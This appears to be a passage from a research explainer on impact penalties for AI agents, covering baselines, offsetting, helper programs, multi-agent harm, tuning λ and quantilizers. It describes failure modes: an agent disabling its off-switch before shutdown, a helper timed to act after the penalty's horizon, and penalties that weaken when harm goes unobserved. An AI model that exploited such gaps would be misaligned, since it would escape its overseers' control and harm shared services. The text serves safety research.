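The simplest baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents whose relative reachability or attainable utility penalty used this baseline took the sushi off the belt. Using the world in which the agent never acted as the baseline removes this incentive, because the customer eats the sushi in that world too.

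Doing nothing can be dangerous. For example, an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it stopped steering. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a penalty measured against that outcome would not discourage the agent from spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone has to define such a default for every task. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy to judge an agent's performance against that of an agent that always hands decisions to a human. This comparison could also serve as a baseline where human control is safe. Choosing a baseline is easier for the agent with the two quotas, because an idle agent sends no requests.

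### Undoing good and bad effects

Offsetting means undoing one's own effects to get closer to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues rewarded an agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under some penalties that used inaction as the baseline, the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent receives one penalty for lifting the vase and none for leaving it alone afterwards. But a comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. In one of their examples, an agent can disable its off-switch two steps before shutdown. With the discount rate from their experiments, the one-step penalty for this is 1, while comparing with being shut down gives a penalty of 250. They therefore also simulate what would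 follow if the agent did nothing more.

The repair also discourages useful offsetting. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it, so it has no further reason to close it. They suggest that an agent should be free to undo steps on the way to its task, like opening the door, but not the results of the task, like the rescued vase. A causal model could separate the two when a task has a clear goal state, but they leave the problem open for other tasks.

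An agent can also fail to undo its mistakes. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested several methods in which a simulated agent learns to return to earlier states. The methods worked when mistakes were easy to reverse, but as more of the environment became irreversible, the agent ended up in traps with every method.

### Helpers and other agents

Suppose the agent starts a helper program that sends the 1,000 requests per second. A penalty computed by simulating what happens after the agent stops acting can include the helper's requests, provided that the distance measure includes load. If the helper waits until after the last simulated step to send them, the penalty does not include them.

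Harm can also accumulate across agents. Suppose 30 agents each send 10 requests per second to a service that can handle 200 per second. The service fails, but it would still fail if any one agent sent nothing. If the penalty depends only on whether the service fails, each agent's penalty is zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others. This could keep the agents from deliberately relying on one another, but each would then evaluate its 10 requests as if nobody else sent any, and those requests would look harmless. Armstrong and Levinstein also use this effect on purpose, in an example where two low-impact AIs each compute one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each assumes the other is off, so it expects the laser to miss and its own output to have no impact, but together they deflect the asteroid.

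A shared limit on the traffic of all agents and their helpers would handle both cases, if the operator knew to impose it. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026) proposes protecting a supervisor's ability to intervene across a whole group of agents, rather than protecting each agent's own options. So far this is a research agenda, which includes looking for cases where no intervention can stop the harm without also stopping the service.

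### Setting λ

Designers could start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that the next small reduction might lead straight to dangerous behavior. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, a harmless plan scores 2 at a distance of 1, and a harmful plan scores 12 at a distance of 5. Above λ = 2.4 the agent does nothing, and below 2.4 it chooses the harmful plan. No λ makes it choose the harmless one, because the harmful plan has a higher score per unit of distance.

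Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put an upper bound on the objective. If no plan can score more than 2, the agent chooses the harmless plan at every λ between 0 and 2. The designers have to set the bound low enough that a harmless plan can nearly reach it.

In the gridworld with the crate, Turner and colleagues could apparently lower the penalty weight λ until the agent was effective, and side effects began only at small values of λ. In SafeLife, the agent stopped moving when λ was set too high.

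Overman and Bayati adjust λ during operation. If ℓ is the harm observed after a step, on a scale from 0 to 1, and α is the target rate, then

new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. They prove that the long-run rate of harm does not exceed α, even if circumstances change, as long as a high enough λ always leads to a safe default. In a gridworld where the number of animals at risk varied with the season, their method earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for attainable utility preservation with a fixed λ, at nearly the same rate of harm.

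The guarantee holds only if someone observes the harm. With η = 0.1 and α = 10%, λ falls by 0.01 after every step that appears safe. If nobody observes the queue, every step appears safe, and the rule keeps weakening the penalty while the queue grows. Overman and Bayati also caution that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Unusual plans and harmful ones

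Weak optimization limits departures from ordinary behavior, whereas an impact penalty limits changes in the world. The two differ most on a plan that is unusual but harmless, such as a clever way to compile code that only one engineer in a million would think of. A quantilizer would almost never choose this plan, but an impact penalty would allow it if it changed little else. Conversely, if engineers routinely overload the other company's service, imitating them does not protect the service, but an impact penalty that counts the load could.

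A quantilizer can limit a harm that nobody detects, as long as the harm is rare in ordinary behavior. An impact penalty can discourage even common harms, but only if they show up in its measure of distance.

An operator could use both by discarding plans with a large measured impact and quantilizing the rest. Suppose gaps make up 0.1% of ordinary plans, and the impact measure detects 90% of them while rejecting few harmless plans. The gaps it misses then make up about 0.01% of the remaining plans, so a quantilizer that picks from the top 1% chooses one at most about 1% of the time, instead of up to 10%.
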